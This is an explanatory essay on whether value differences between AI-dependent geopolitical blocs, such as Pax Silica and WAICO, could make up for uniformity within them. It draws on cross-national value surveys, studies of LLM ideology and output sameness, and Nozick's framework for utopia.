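# Can diversity between AI spheres make up for uniformity within them?

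## What are AI spheres, and what could make up for uniformity inside them?

An AI sphere is the people and territory that depend on one power's AI systems, chips and rules. That power would most likely be a state, though it could be a large company. People in a sphere would take advice from its models, send their children to schools that teach with them and deal with public offices that run on them, and they could not easily switch to another supplier. No sphere in this full sense exists in December 2026, but advanced AI may still divide the world into a few of them. This raises a question for political philosophy as well as foreign policy. If people inside each sphere came to hold much the same values and live in much the same way, would it help that people in other spheres lived differently?

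Within-sphere diversity means differences in values and ways of life among people in the same sphere, and between-sphere diversity means such differences between spheres. "Uniformity" means very little within-sphere diversity.

### The two blocs of late 2026

The world does have blocs, which are groups of states around one AI power. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from critical minerals and energy to semiconductors and data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom signed at the start. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. The European Commission had signed for the EU in June.

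China's counterpart is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 governments, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July. Eight more, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed by the end of the month. WAICO is even newer than its rival, and China became the first member to ratify the agreement only in November. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the founding membership at 38 that month.

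Only Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Chan and Tang (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*, that the country's AI minister went to Washington in June to join Pax Silica and was in Shanghai three weeks later for the WAICO signing. Kazakhstan wants technology partnerships, manufacturing jobs and a place in the supply chain from the American side, and a voice in setting standards from the Chinese side. It also has an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves the American chipmaker Nvidia and, by local officials' count, received a record $2.8 billion of Chinese direct investment in 2025.

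Kazakhstan's double membership reflects its dependence on foreign technology. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first came into service late because the government had to wait for an American export licence, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank. President Tokayev told the Shanghai conference that no country "should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence". But Kazakhstan cannot make the core technology itself, so in practice he is choosing among suppliers.

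Washington wants to end such arrangements. The State Department told partners that they cannot be trusted members of Pax Silica while they take a substantive part in initiatives that advance "a competing vision for super intelligence" (the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). In August, Reuters obtained a blunter draft letter, meant for the 35 countries behind a separate AI Opportunity Statement. Its central line was "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*).

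So far the pressure has not divided countries cleanly between WAICO and Pax Silica. Kazakhstan still belonged to both in late October. Indonesia belongs to WAICO, and the vice chair of its National Economic Council says it should be able to belong to both. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, says it is considering WAICO. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that ten governments, including those of Singapore and India, signed a further declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology in November. Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did most of Pax Silica, so its absence proves little. The ten signatories may be the start of a tighter inner group, or they may only reflect who was invited to one summit.

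Today's arrangements fit the three parts of the definition of a sphere to different degrees. Dependence on chips is already strong. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance (roughly, the computing power available for training and running AI) at about 75 percent in May 2025, with China second at 15 percent. Even for Britain and Germany, rich countries without powerful frontier models of their own, access to advanced AI "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing", according to two Carnegie Endowment researchers whom Chan and Tang quote. The leading AI companies hold some of the same power, and Segal points out that they could cut a weaker state off from models or computing in a dispute over taxes or content rules.

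Shared rules are much more limited. Pax Silica deals with supply chains, WAICO has barely been founded, and neither commits its members to a common view of how people should live. The remaining thing that members of a sphere could share is the AI systems themselves.

### The porous software border

A government can count chips and stop them at a port, but models are harder to control. In *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, García-Herrero (2026) argues that policy can isolate the hardware supply chain, but that software crosses borders so easily that a complete separation between the blocs is impossible. The main reason is open-weight models, whose trained parameters the developer publishes for anyone to download. Once people have copied the file, neither the developer nor a government can recall it.

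Many models already cross from one sphere to another. Developers around the world download and run Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, and Stanciuc reports that cheap models like these have been steadily taking market share from proprietary American systems. In Saudi Arabia, the startup Humain has unveiled a platform that runs on a Chinese company's open model, while the kingdom expands its computing with Nvidia's chips. Japan, one of Washington's closest allies, will not reject cheaper Chinese models for "lower-risk applications", according to a Kyoto professor whom Chan and Tang interviewed. In the other direction, developers built the two flagship Kazakh-language models on weights published by the American company Meta.

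This is good evidence against the picture of two sealed worlds, at least for now, but "impossible" looks too strong. Downloaded weights stay available but become outdated, and a developer that publishes this year's model can decline to publish next year's. Large models also need advanced chips to run at scale, so whoever controls the hardware has some control over which models people can use. Governments can also restrict the uses that matter most to them without policing every laptop. The US government could, for example, keep Chinese models out of government contracts and sensitive infrastructure. Hobbyists and small firms could therefore remain free to use foreign models while schools, courts and the police were barred from them, and those institutions are where a sphere would most shape how people live.

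Segal gives another reason to think spheres could form. If building leading models continues to require huge amounts of energy, computing and capital, and if AI systems can speed up their own improvement, middle powers may never catch up. They would have to rent the most capable systems from one of very few owners, on that owner's terms. However, China's practice of publishing weights makes other countries less reliant on the United States, and the French company Mistral released a model in October 2026 that outperforms some advanced Chinese ones.

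### Why the inside of a sphere might become uniform, and why it might not

The argument that AI would make a sphere uniform starts from how much human variety depends on many different people doing work such as teaching and applying rules. A million teachers do not teach history in the same way. Two officials may read the same vague rule differently, so a family turned down by one may be approved by the other. If one supplier's models took over most of this work, a single set of leanings would replace many separate ones.

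In everyday advice, an AI system's slight tilt towards one view of marriage or ambition would recur across hundreds of millions of conversations. In schools, the same system would decide which essays count as well argued, and children learn quickly what earns a good mark. An AI administration would apply one reading of each rule everywhere, and its owner could change that reading overnight. Policing may matter most, because unpopular ways of life have often survived when the authorities lacked the staff to stamp them out, and cheap automated surveillance would remove that protection. The first three effects could come about through convenience, but the last needs a government that wants conformity.

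There are grounds for doubt, though. People can depend on a supplier without agreeing with it, and one model can serve very different purposes. The Kazakh-language models are a small-scale example, since their developers adapted American weights to another language. A power could also let each school, congregation or town instruct its AI systems as it liked, and its laws might even require this. A bloc can also have several suppliers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete within the United States, and Mistral operates in the EU, which has signed Pax Silica. Families, religions and languages shaped people long before AI did, and will continue to do so even if chatbots are polite about all of them. Cheap AI labour might even help small minorities, by giving speakers of small languages tutors and translators they could never afford before.

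It is unclear which of these forces would be stronger, and the answer depends partly on how much AI systems' values differ to begin with. Uniformity within a sphere is therefore an assumption here, made to explore what would follow from it. Uniformity can also be partial. People might share a moral outlook and still differ in food, music and work, or keep their old customs while their moral views converged.

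Value lock-in is the point after which the values that guide powerful actors are very unlikely to change. A sphere can be uniform without having reached that point, because people who agree can still change their minds together. But with few dissenters inside the sphere, the prompt to change would more often have to come from outside it.

### Four things that other spheres might supply

The claim that diversity between spheres makes up for uniformity within them is incomplete without saying what is lost. When the people around you all become alike, you lose at least four different things, and other spheres could replace each of them only under its own conditions.

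One benefit of diversity between spheres is choice. A person whose convictions or temperament do not fit the surrounding society may want to live elsewhere. Exit, meaning moving to another society that will admit them or founding a new one, can give them what their neighbours no longer offer. They must know that the alternative exists, be free to leave, and find a society willing to admit them. The benefit goes to particular living people, so a pleasant society that refuses them entry does not help them.

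People can also learn by comparing societies. If one society raises children communally and another leaves it to parents, observers can look at how the children fare and learn something neither society could have found out alone. Nobody has to migrate for this to work, but honest information has to cross the border, the two societies have to be similar enough in other respects for the comparison to be meaningful, and somebody has to be able to act on the lesson.

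Insurance against moral error requires even less contact between spheres. Past societies were confident about practices that most people now find appalling, and ours may be making equally serious mistakes. Suppose that each of two value systems has an even chance of being badly wrong, independently of the other. If the whole world follows one system, the probability that all of it goes wrong is one half. If the two systems divide the world equally, that probability falls to one quarter, because both systems would have to be wrong. The average share of the world that goes wrong is one half in both cases, so on these numbers the division makes the worst outcome less likely without improving the expected one. This protection also depends on the errors being independent. Two spheres that differ over religion but make the same mistake about, say, the treatment of animals provide no insurance against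 that mistake.

Lastly, variety may be good in itself. Value pluralists hold that there are many real goods, that they conflict, and that no single scale ranks them. On that view, a contemplative society and an adventurous one each achieve a good that the other must give up, and a world with both is richer even if neither has heard of the other. This is the most disputed of the four. Someone who thinks that only the quality of individual lives matters will value variety only for its effect on those lives.

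An arrangement can supply one of these goods and fail to supply another. Suppose there are two spheres of equal size, one centred on religious observance and the other on individual achievement, and neither people nor news can cross between them. This provides some insurance, because if one way of life rests on a grave moral mistake, the mistake affects half of humanity instead of all of it. It also provides variety for those who value it. But a devout woman born into the achievement sphere has no more choice than if the other sphere did not exist, and neither population can learn from the other. If news can cross, people can compare the two ways of life, but she still cannot leave. If people can cross too, she can leave, provided the religious sphere admits her. But if most of her compatriots then follow, or if each side copies the other until they are hard to tell apart, the insurance and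 the variety start to shrink.

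## How much variety in values lies between blocs, and how much within them?

How much variety a uniform sphere loses depends on where people's differences in values lie today. If they lay mostly between countries, people would lose little from uniformity, because their neighbours would already agree with them. The more neighbours differ, the more variety other spheres would have to replace. Diversity can be split into a part within groups and a part between them, using either the variance of people's answers or a count of their value systems.

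### Splitting the variance

Variance is the average squared distance of a group's answers from the group's average. If everyone in two equally large spheres answers the same question about values, the variance of all the answers is the sum of a within-group part and a between-group part. The within-group part is the average of the variances inside the two spheres. The between-group part is the variance that would remain if each person gave their own sphere's average answer. The between-group share is the between-group part divided by the total variance.

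Suppose 15% of the total variance lies between spheres, which is about the figure for the United States and China in one of the surveys below. On a yes-or-no question, you get this share when about 69% of one sphere and 31% of the other answer yes, so nearly a third of each sphere sides with the other's majority. If each sphere then becomes uniform, the variance within spheres falls to zero, and the variance between them has to grow to equal the old total if the total is to stay the same. Because that variance depends on the square of the gap between the two averages, the gap has to grow to about 2.6 times its size (the square root of 1/0.15), from about 39 percentage points to 100, with everyone in one sphere saying yes and everyone in the other saying no.

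The smaller the share, the further the averages have to move. The factor is 2.2 for a share of 20%, 4.5 for 5% and 10 for 1%.

Even if the averages did move that far, the new world would still lack some of the old one's diversity. Someone who wanted to answer no in a sphere where everyone else answered yes would have nobody nearby who agreed, whereas before, nearly a third of their neighbours did. On a question with graded answers, nobody would hold a middle position any more. Variance measures how far apart people's answers are, so it can be as high for two distant groups as for a population spread over many positions.

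### Counting value systems

A count of value systems captures some of what variance misses. The effective number of value systems is 1/(p₁² + p₂² + …), where each p is the share of people who hold a given system. If four systems each have a quarter of the population, the effective number is 4. If one has 90% and another 10%, it is 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2, which fits a population that is barely divided. The sum of the squared shares is also the probability that two people picked at random hold the same system. Political scientists use the same formula to count the effective number of parties in a parliament.

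If two equal spheres each have five equally common value systems, and three of the five exist in both, the world has seven systems. Each shared system has 20% of humanity, and each of the other four has 10%. The squares of these shares add up to 3 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.16, so the effective number is 1/0.16 = 6.25. Either sphere on its own has an effective number of 5, so the differences between the spheres contribute a factor of 6.25/5 = 1.25. That factor would be 2 if the spheres had no system in common, and 1 if they were identical.

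Once each sphere is uniform, the number inside each is 1 and the world's total is at most 2. It reaches 2 only if the spheres are equal in size and settle on different systems. With a 70–30 split of humanity it is 1.7, and if both spheres settle on the same system it is 1. Differences between two spheres can therefore at most double the variety within them. To get back to 6.25 with uniform spheres, the world would need at least seven of them, all different.

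Most of this loss happens well before each sphere is completely uniform. Suppose one system in each sphere, not found in the other, grows to 80% of that sphere's population, while the remaining four split the other 20% equally. The world's effective number then falls to about 3.0, less than half its earlier value.

| Situation | Effective number inside each sphere | Factor from differences between spheres | World total |
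|---|---|---|---|
| Five systems in each sphere, three of them shared | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| One system at 80% in each sphere, a different one in each | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Uniform spheres with different systems | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Uniform spheres with the same system | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The count is also limited, because it treats any two systems as equally different. Two uniform spheres would score 2 whether they disagreed about nearly everything or only about whether shops may open on Sunday.

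### What surveys find

There is no agreed list of the world's value systems, so survey researchers measure variety in values as variance, and most of their evidence compares countries. The share of variance between countries is still an upper limit on the share between blocs, because each bloc contains many countries that differ among themselves.

Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies of four values: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, competitiveness (which the original scheme calls "masculinity") and unease about uncertainty. Only 16% to 21% of the variance lay between the 32 countries and regions, and the rest lay within them. Each data point was the average of a sample, such as a group of students or managers. Averaging removes the differences between members of a sample, so the share between countries should be even smaller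 among individuals. Taras and colleagues cite an earlier reanalysis by Gerhart and Fang, who found that country explained only 1% to 7% of the variance in answers to the company survey on which the four scales are based.

Occupation sometimes distinguished people's values better than nationality did. When Taras and colleagues sorted the samples into seven occupational groups, about half of the variance in acceptance of unequal power lay between the groups. They suggest that a Manhattan lawyer's work values may be closer to those of a lawyer in Shanghai than to those of a construction worker a few blocks away. Any sphere will have both lawyers and builders, so this kind of variety does not require several spheres. But it does require that different working lives keep producing different outlooks, and a shared AI tutor for the lawyer's children and the builder's might weaken that effect.

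A low share between countries could mean that people disagree everywhere or that they agree everywhere. If they already agree, there is not much variety to lose. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared how much importance people give to different values among students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359) and World Value Survey samples from 62 countries (84,887). They found more consensus than disagreement across countries. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only views on the importance of conformity seemed to be shared within countries but differ between them.

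So part of the diversity that seems to be at stake may not exist, at least at this level of generality. People who all value autonomy can still disagree about whether a daughter may choose her own husband, and countries differ more on more specific questions. *Progressing Discourse from "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) uses answers from 147,260 people in 88 countries to sort areas of life by how much they vary with culture. Religion and sexuality are near the top of the list. In a narrower set of 59 countries, with fewer Western ones, about 31% of the variance on sexuality and 26% on religion lay between countries, against 9% on science and technology. If 31% of the variance lies between two groups of equal size, their averages would need to be only 1.8 times as far apart as they are now to replace all the variance within the groups. Differences between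 spheres would therefore have the best chance of making up for uniformity within them on sex and religion. These are also subjects on which people who do not fit in may most want to leave.

### Distances between countries, and where the blocs run

Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, directly measured how much the two leading AI powers differ culturally. They applied a statistic from population genetics to World Values Survey answers that 170,247 people in 80 countries gave between 2005 and 2014. For each question, they divided the between-group variance by the total variance, then averaged the results over all the questions on values, beliefs and behaviour that they judged people could pass on culturally. Scores range from 0, when two populations give the same mix of answers, to 1, when each population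 is uniform and the two give opposite answers. The United States and China scored 0.150, the 15% in the example above. The scale is not linear, so a score of 0.6 does not mean twice the distance of 0.3.

Set beside the blocs of 2026, the same scores give an odd picture.

| Country | Bloc in 2026 | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Pax Silica | 0.035 | 0.131 |
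| Singapore | Pax Silica | 0.038 | 0.124 |
| South Korea | Pax Silica | 0.092 | 0.073 |
| Japan | Pax Silica | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Kazakhstan | both | 0.107 | 0.099 |
| Russia | WAICO | 0.085 | 0.089 |
| Vietnam | WAICO | 0.182 | 0.057 |
| Indonesia | WAICO | 0.178 | 0.167 |
| Pakistan | WAICO | 0.178 | 0.240 |

Australia and Vietnam are where one would expect. But South Koreans answered more like the Chinese than like Americans, even though their government was among the first to join the American bloc. Pakistan, which signed China's founding agreement, is much further from China in its answers than the United States is. Governments seem to have chosen blocs for chips, investment and security, and the line between the blocs cuts across differences in values at least as often as it follows them. If spheres grew out of these blocs, each would start with a large part of the world's variety in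 values, and so would have more to lose by becoming uniform.

Large countries are mixed as well. Muthukrishna and colleagues also measured the average distance between regions of the same country or union, and got 0.11 for India, 0.09 for the European Union, 0.05 for China and 0.01 for the United States. India's regions are about as far from one another as the United States is from Kazakhstan. The low American figure means that the mix of opinions is similar across regions, though people within every town may still disagree fiercely.

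All of these are snapshots, and national averages change. In World Values Survey data from 76 countries, they drifted apart between 1981 and 2022, most of all on tolerance and self-expression. The spread of national averages (their standard deviation) grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable (to 2.4 times its initial size) and by 61% on euthanasia. So on at least one question, averages can move apart by nearly the factor of 2.6 within about forty years. But that question was among the fastest-moving of the 40 examined, and 13 did not diverge at all. The gap opened mainly between rich Western countries and everyone else, while countries in the same region grew more alike.

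In the same data, countries whose citizens agree more with one another tend to differ more from the rest of the world, as compensation would require. But the link is very weak. A country that is one standard deviation more uniform than another is, on average, only about 0.07 standard deviations more distinctive. If this held for spheres too, growing uniformity within them would come with only slightly larger differences between them.

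Belonging to different blocs may drive countries' values apart. In *Clashing Values*, Akaliyski and Welzel (2020) studied European surveys from 1990 to 2014 and found that cultures had diverged along the new geopolitical division of the continent after the fall of Soviet-type communism. The divergence was clearest on emancipative values, which put individual freedom above obedience to the group. Populations may have moved apart because their governments took different sides, or they may already have been moving apart when governments chose sides to suit them. The blocs of 2026 cut across values today, and their values would come to differ more over time only if belonging to a bloc changes them.

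### Noise, and institutions

Surveys probably understate the share of variance in values that lies between societies. People misread questions, answer carelessly or change their minds from one week to the next, which adds to the measured variance within a country. These errors hardly affect a national average, because random errors largely cancel out over a thousand respondents. If half of the within-group variance in the 15% example were noise, the true between-group share would be 0.15/(0.15 + 0.425), or about 26%, and the averages would have to move 2.0 times as far apart instead of 2.6.

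Other errors exaggerate the differences between countries. If people in one country tend to pick extreme answers and people in another prefer the middle of the scale, their averages can differ even when their values are the same. Muthukrishna and colleagues guarded against this by merging answers such as "agree" and "strongly agree", and Fischer and Schwartz tested for effects of response style and ruled them out as an explanation of their results. Noise is therefore the bigger worry. Correcting for it would somewhat strengthen the case that diversity between blocs can make up for uniformity within them, but most of the variance would still lie within groups, since even a between-group share of 26% leaves about three quarters there.

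Institutions can differ more between countries than opinions do. Suppose that 60% of people in one country want divorce to be legal, and 40% in another. Only 4% of the variance in opinion then lies between the two countries. But if each majority gets its way, one country permits divorce and the other forbids it, and all of the variance in the law lies between them. Laws, schools and tax systems also shape people's lives, so crossing a border can change someone's life far more than the 4% figure suggests. Taras and colleagues allow that country may be the best grouping for language, customs and other aspects of culture that their four scales do not measure.

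This is a good reply in defence of diversity between spheres, but it is weaker for uniform spheres than for today's countries. A law permitting divorce produces variety only because some people want to use it and others do not. In a sphere where everyone held the same view of marriage, a permissive law and a strict one might lead to much the same marriages. Institutions can also differ without making people's lives differ. Two spheres could have opposite electoral systems and still bring up children in the same way.

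### Do AI systems from different blocs hold different values?

The surveys describe people whose values mostly formed before they used AI. If AI systems come to do much of the teaching and advising in each sphere, the differences between those systems will matter too.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for differences in values among 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported, without mentioning that they were interested in its judgement. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked how favourable the writer seemed towards the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They had also tagged each figure by political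 outlook, so they could average the ratings for, say, environmentalists or advocates of central planning. They used this method instead of opinion questionnaires because small changes in wording can alter a model's answers to direct questions.

The models differed by region. Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minorities, and Russian models to critics of the West. When Buyl and colleagues compared American models prompted in English with Chinese models prompted in Chinese, the American models' relative favourites were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models' were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The Arabic-speaking region, with two models from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, stood out most. The UAE signed November's declaration on protecting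 sensitive AI technology alongside Washington's partners, so differences between models, like those between populations, don't follow bloc lines.

The models also differed within the two leading countries. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures than xAI's Grok was, while Grok was more favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was comparatively favourable to figures associated with disadvantaged groups and sustainability, and Baidu's model to those associated with central planning. The same model's positions also varied between languages. A single supplier's system might therefore preserve some variety in a sphere whose people speak several languages, though its owner would not be obliged to keep those differences.

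These comparisons are between averages, so they do not show how much of the variation among models lies between blocs, which is the figure needed for comparison with the 15% for people. The models date from 2024, and governments and companies have strong reasons to shape what a model writes about political figures. Two models could disagree sharply about a dissident and still give the same advice to a couple who cannot agree on where to live.

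On less political requests, models do seem to produce similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. The maximum score was 1, and answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. Answers from different models to the same request averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. China's DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the other model's country made almost no difference. When asked to describe some iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

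But these numbers exaggerate the sameness. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out that two answers to the same request will resemble each other simply because they share a topic, so answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison. They looked instead at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the lower end of the range Jiang and colleagues found between models. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used for strong convergence. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real convergence remains. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so it is unknown how this convergence compares with that among people.

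Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. They calculated the effective number from entropy, which gives rare answers more weight than the sum of squared shares does. It came to 6.2 kinds of metaphor for all the answers, but many of the rare kinds came from models that listed several metaphors at once. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river and the effective number fell to 1.9. With squared shares it could not be above 1.4, since the rivers alone contribute 0.72 to the sum. For a reader who takes the first answer, three competing American companies provided little more variety than one would have.

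Schaeffer and colleagues found, however, that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse. Much of the sameness is therefore in the models' default answers, and users who want something else can often get it by asking. In a uniform sphere, that would depend on how much freedom the sphere's owner gave users and whether anyone still thought to ask.

Neither of these studies measured moral values, and the evidence of sameness comes mostly from creative writing. Together with the findings on political figures, that evidence suggests that systems from different blocs may differ most on questions their makers or governments care about, and much less on others. Such differences would give the world two official views of recent history, but they would do less to preserve different views of friendship, ambition or what makes a good childhood, on which governments have no official position.

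Any of this would change the survey figures only if people's values followed the systems. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how that might happen. Models learn from what people write and people learn from what models write, so each can take its own views, repeated by the other, as new evidence. In the paper's mathematical model, this feedback leads a whole population to settle on a confident false belief if people trust the AI too much. The paper calls this outcome lock-in, which is narrower than value lock-in because it concerns false beliefs and not every fixed set of values. In its simulations, diversity starts to fall well before the population reaches that state. The paper also reports losses of conceptual diversity in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, that coincided with the release of new model versions. It describes these losses as partial support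 for the hypothesis.

Timing alone is limited evidence, because a new version may attract different users or different tasks. But if the mechanism is real, it reduces variety within a population without pushing populations apart. Where two spheres' systems differed, as they do on dissidents and party leaders, people in each might settle on a different view, and the effective number on that subject would approach 2. The effective number would approach 1 on subjects where the systems gave much the same answers, since the spheres could converge on the same view even without contact.

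## Would AI spheres meet the conditions of the framework for utopia and the archipelago?

The American philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known case for letting societies differ from one another while each is as strict internally as its members like. Most of his *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. In the last part, he argues that such a state would also be inspiring, because many kinds of community could flourish under it. A defender of uniform AI spheres might borrow this argument by treating the spheres as the communities, but it applies only if the spheres meet its conditions.

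### A world that anyone may leave

Nozick starts from how much people differ. He names some three dozen, among them Socrates, Elizabeth Taylor, Gandhi, Emma Goldman and Frank Sinatra, and asks what single society would suit them all, including whether it would be rural or urban, whether people would marry, and whether parents would bring up their own children. He finds it incredible that one set of answers could be best for everyone. This could be true even if each person has a kind of life that is objectively best for them, so long as those lives are too different for one kind of community to serve them all. People also have to trade some goods against others, such as security against adventure, and they would not all strike the same balance. Utopia would therefore be "a framework for utopias", or meta-utopia, in which people join together to live as they think best and nobody may impose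 their vision on anyone else.

The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) breaks the argument into three steps: a utopia is a world that its members judge to be the best possible, no single world passes that test for everyone, and only a meta-utopia can stably accommodate this disagreement. The second step is easy to accept, but the first and third rest on a thought experiment.

In Nozick's thought experiment, you can create any world you like, including the people in it. Everyone there has the same power, so anyone who dislikes your world can leave for one they create, and the people in that world can do the same. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another that they would rather live in and that they believe would also last. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave in this way an "association", and one that some people may not leave an "east-berlin".

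The power to leave protects people and lets them bargain. If you made yourself absolute monarch, your subjects would create the same world without you. Suppose a doctor's work is worth 100 to a village, which offers her 40. Another village that values her equally can offer 50, and a third can offer 60. The villages cannot collude to keep her pay down, because she can create as many rival villages as she likes by imagining them, so the offers rise until she receives about 100. This reasoning comes from the economics of competitive markets. A community can still share everything equally if all its members agree to.

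Nozick forbids the creator of a world to describe its people in a way that he knows will make them want to live there, whether by giving them that wish directly or through an upbringing that will produce it. Otherwise, a would-be tyrant could imagine subjects who want nothing more than to be his slaves, and they would never leave.

### When stability means less than it seems

The definition of a stable world is circular because it refers to other stable worlds, and a small example shows that this circularity causes problems. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, thinks it is harmless because the definition can be unfolded step by step. A world is stable if either nobody in it prefers another world, or every world that somebody prefers would itself break up because one of its members prefers a stable world, and so on.

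Suppose there are only three possible worlds, and Ann and Bob live in all of them. Bob is Ann's slave in one, Ann is Bob's slave in another, and they are equals in the third. Each would most like to be the master, then an equal, then a slave. The definition allows the world where Bob is a slave to be the stable one. Ann doesn't want to leave it, and Bob has no stable world to move to, because Ann would leave either of the others for the one where she is master. By similar reasoning, either of the other two could be the stable one instead, and the definition does not determine which. So a "utopia" might be terrible for one of its two inhabitants, or it might be the world of equals, which neither of them likes best.

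A stricter definition would call a world stable only if no inhabitant can imagine a better one, whether or not the better one would last. None of the three worlds meets this definition, so slavery no longer counts as a utopia, but there may be no utopia at all. Nozick admits he has not shown that stable worlds exist. There would be none if, for example, every community of *n* people had *n*² units of welfare to divide equally. Each member would get *n*, so everyone would keep leaving for a larger community.

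If we keep the circular definition but also let Ann and Bob each live alone, which both rank below equality and above slavery, Bob's slavery can no longer be stable. Even if every shared world he prefers would collapse, he can leave to live alone, and nobody else's departure can end that. Ann's slavery can't be stable either, for the same reason. The world of equals becomes the only stable one. Neither of them ever goes to live alone, but having a tolerable place to go without anyone's consent protects them both.

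Real people may also stay in a community they don't prefer, because moving costs too much or somebody stops them. Bader concludes that a stable community counts as a utopia only if neither cost nor coercion keeps people there. He adds that people may also be stuck because they would all prefer to move together but fail to coordinate, or because they wrongly believe that a better community is about to collapse.

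Bader's most damaging objection is that the definition of stability looks only at whether a community's present members are satisfied, not at how it became stable. A ruler could therefore make a community stable by killing its dissatisfied members or brainwashing them into loving it. This would be wrong under Nozick's theory of rights, but he wanted his argument about utopia to stand without that theory. He bans designing people's wants in the imagined worlds, but nothing in the definition of stability extends that ban to the real one.

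Bader also denies that the argument singles out the minimal state. If people stay where they are because they can't afford to move, a government that taxed everyone to cover the cost of moving might bring them closer to utopia than one that only kept the peace.

### From imagined worlds to real communities

Nozick lists four ways in which the real world falls short of the model. You cannot create the companions you want, so there may be too few like-minded people to start your community. Communities can invade or otherwise harm one another. Finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money. And some communities will try to keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. He also warns that coming close to meeting all the conditions might be worse than falling far short of them.

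In his other main argument, he assumes for the sake of argument that one kind of society is best for everybody. People would still have to find out what it is, and he doubts they could design it, any more than cavemen could have planned the best possible society for all time. The alternative is a "filter device", which starts with many candidates and throws out the bad ones. People try living in various communities and leave or change those they dislike. Some communities empty, some split, and others grow and are copied. New proposals build on the survivors, and people become harder to please as their options improve. Because they keep records, they can also retry a rejected idea when circumstances change. The filter needs a steady supply of new candidates and people who are free to reject them.

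Such a process can keep alive a way of life that only a small minority wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes a 1978 essay in which Nozick asked how many people would choose socialism if they had a reasonably attractive alternative. He took Israel's kibbutzim as a fair test and noted that about six percent of the country's adults lived in one. The figure is only a rough guide to what people choose, since some members will have been born there. But if there were only two spheres, each of them uniform, a way of life that suits six percent would survive only if a whole sphere adopted it.

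People who want to force everyone into one pattern of life will reject the framework. Nozick calls them imperialistic utopians, and distinguishes them from people who would only persuade others and people who are content to live by their own vision. Fowler, in *Stability and Utopia*, objected that the minimal state also forces its ideals on the communities under it. Bader replies that imperialists can still live by their own principles among themselves. A world that is best for each person has to leave out wishes about how other people live, because those cannot all be satisfied together, whereas everyone's wishes about their own community in principle can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests another answer, that anyone who admits how hard it is to identify the best society has a reason to keep the search open. That should persuade an imperialist who has doubts, but it will do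 little to restrain a government that is certain it is right.

The framework would let communities be far more restrictive than the state above them, for example by banning books, regulating sex or insisting that everyone share their income. This seems to permit uniform spheres, but Nozick allows such restrictions only in small communities, not in nations. Members of a small community all meet one another and cannot avoid what offends them, whereas citizens of a nation need only know that nonconformists exist somewhere. Members of a small community may also own its land jointly, which citizens of a nation do not. Even in small communities, Nozick worries that "leave" is a harsh answer to somebody who has spent most of their life there and watched the place change, though "don't join" is a fair answer to an outsider. He remarks that friends of liberty never thought America's existence excused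 the practices of Tsarist Russia. His remedy is for the community to agree, when people join, to compensate them if it changes. They could use the money to move.

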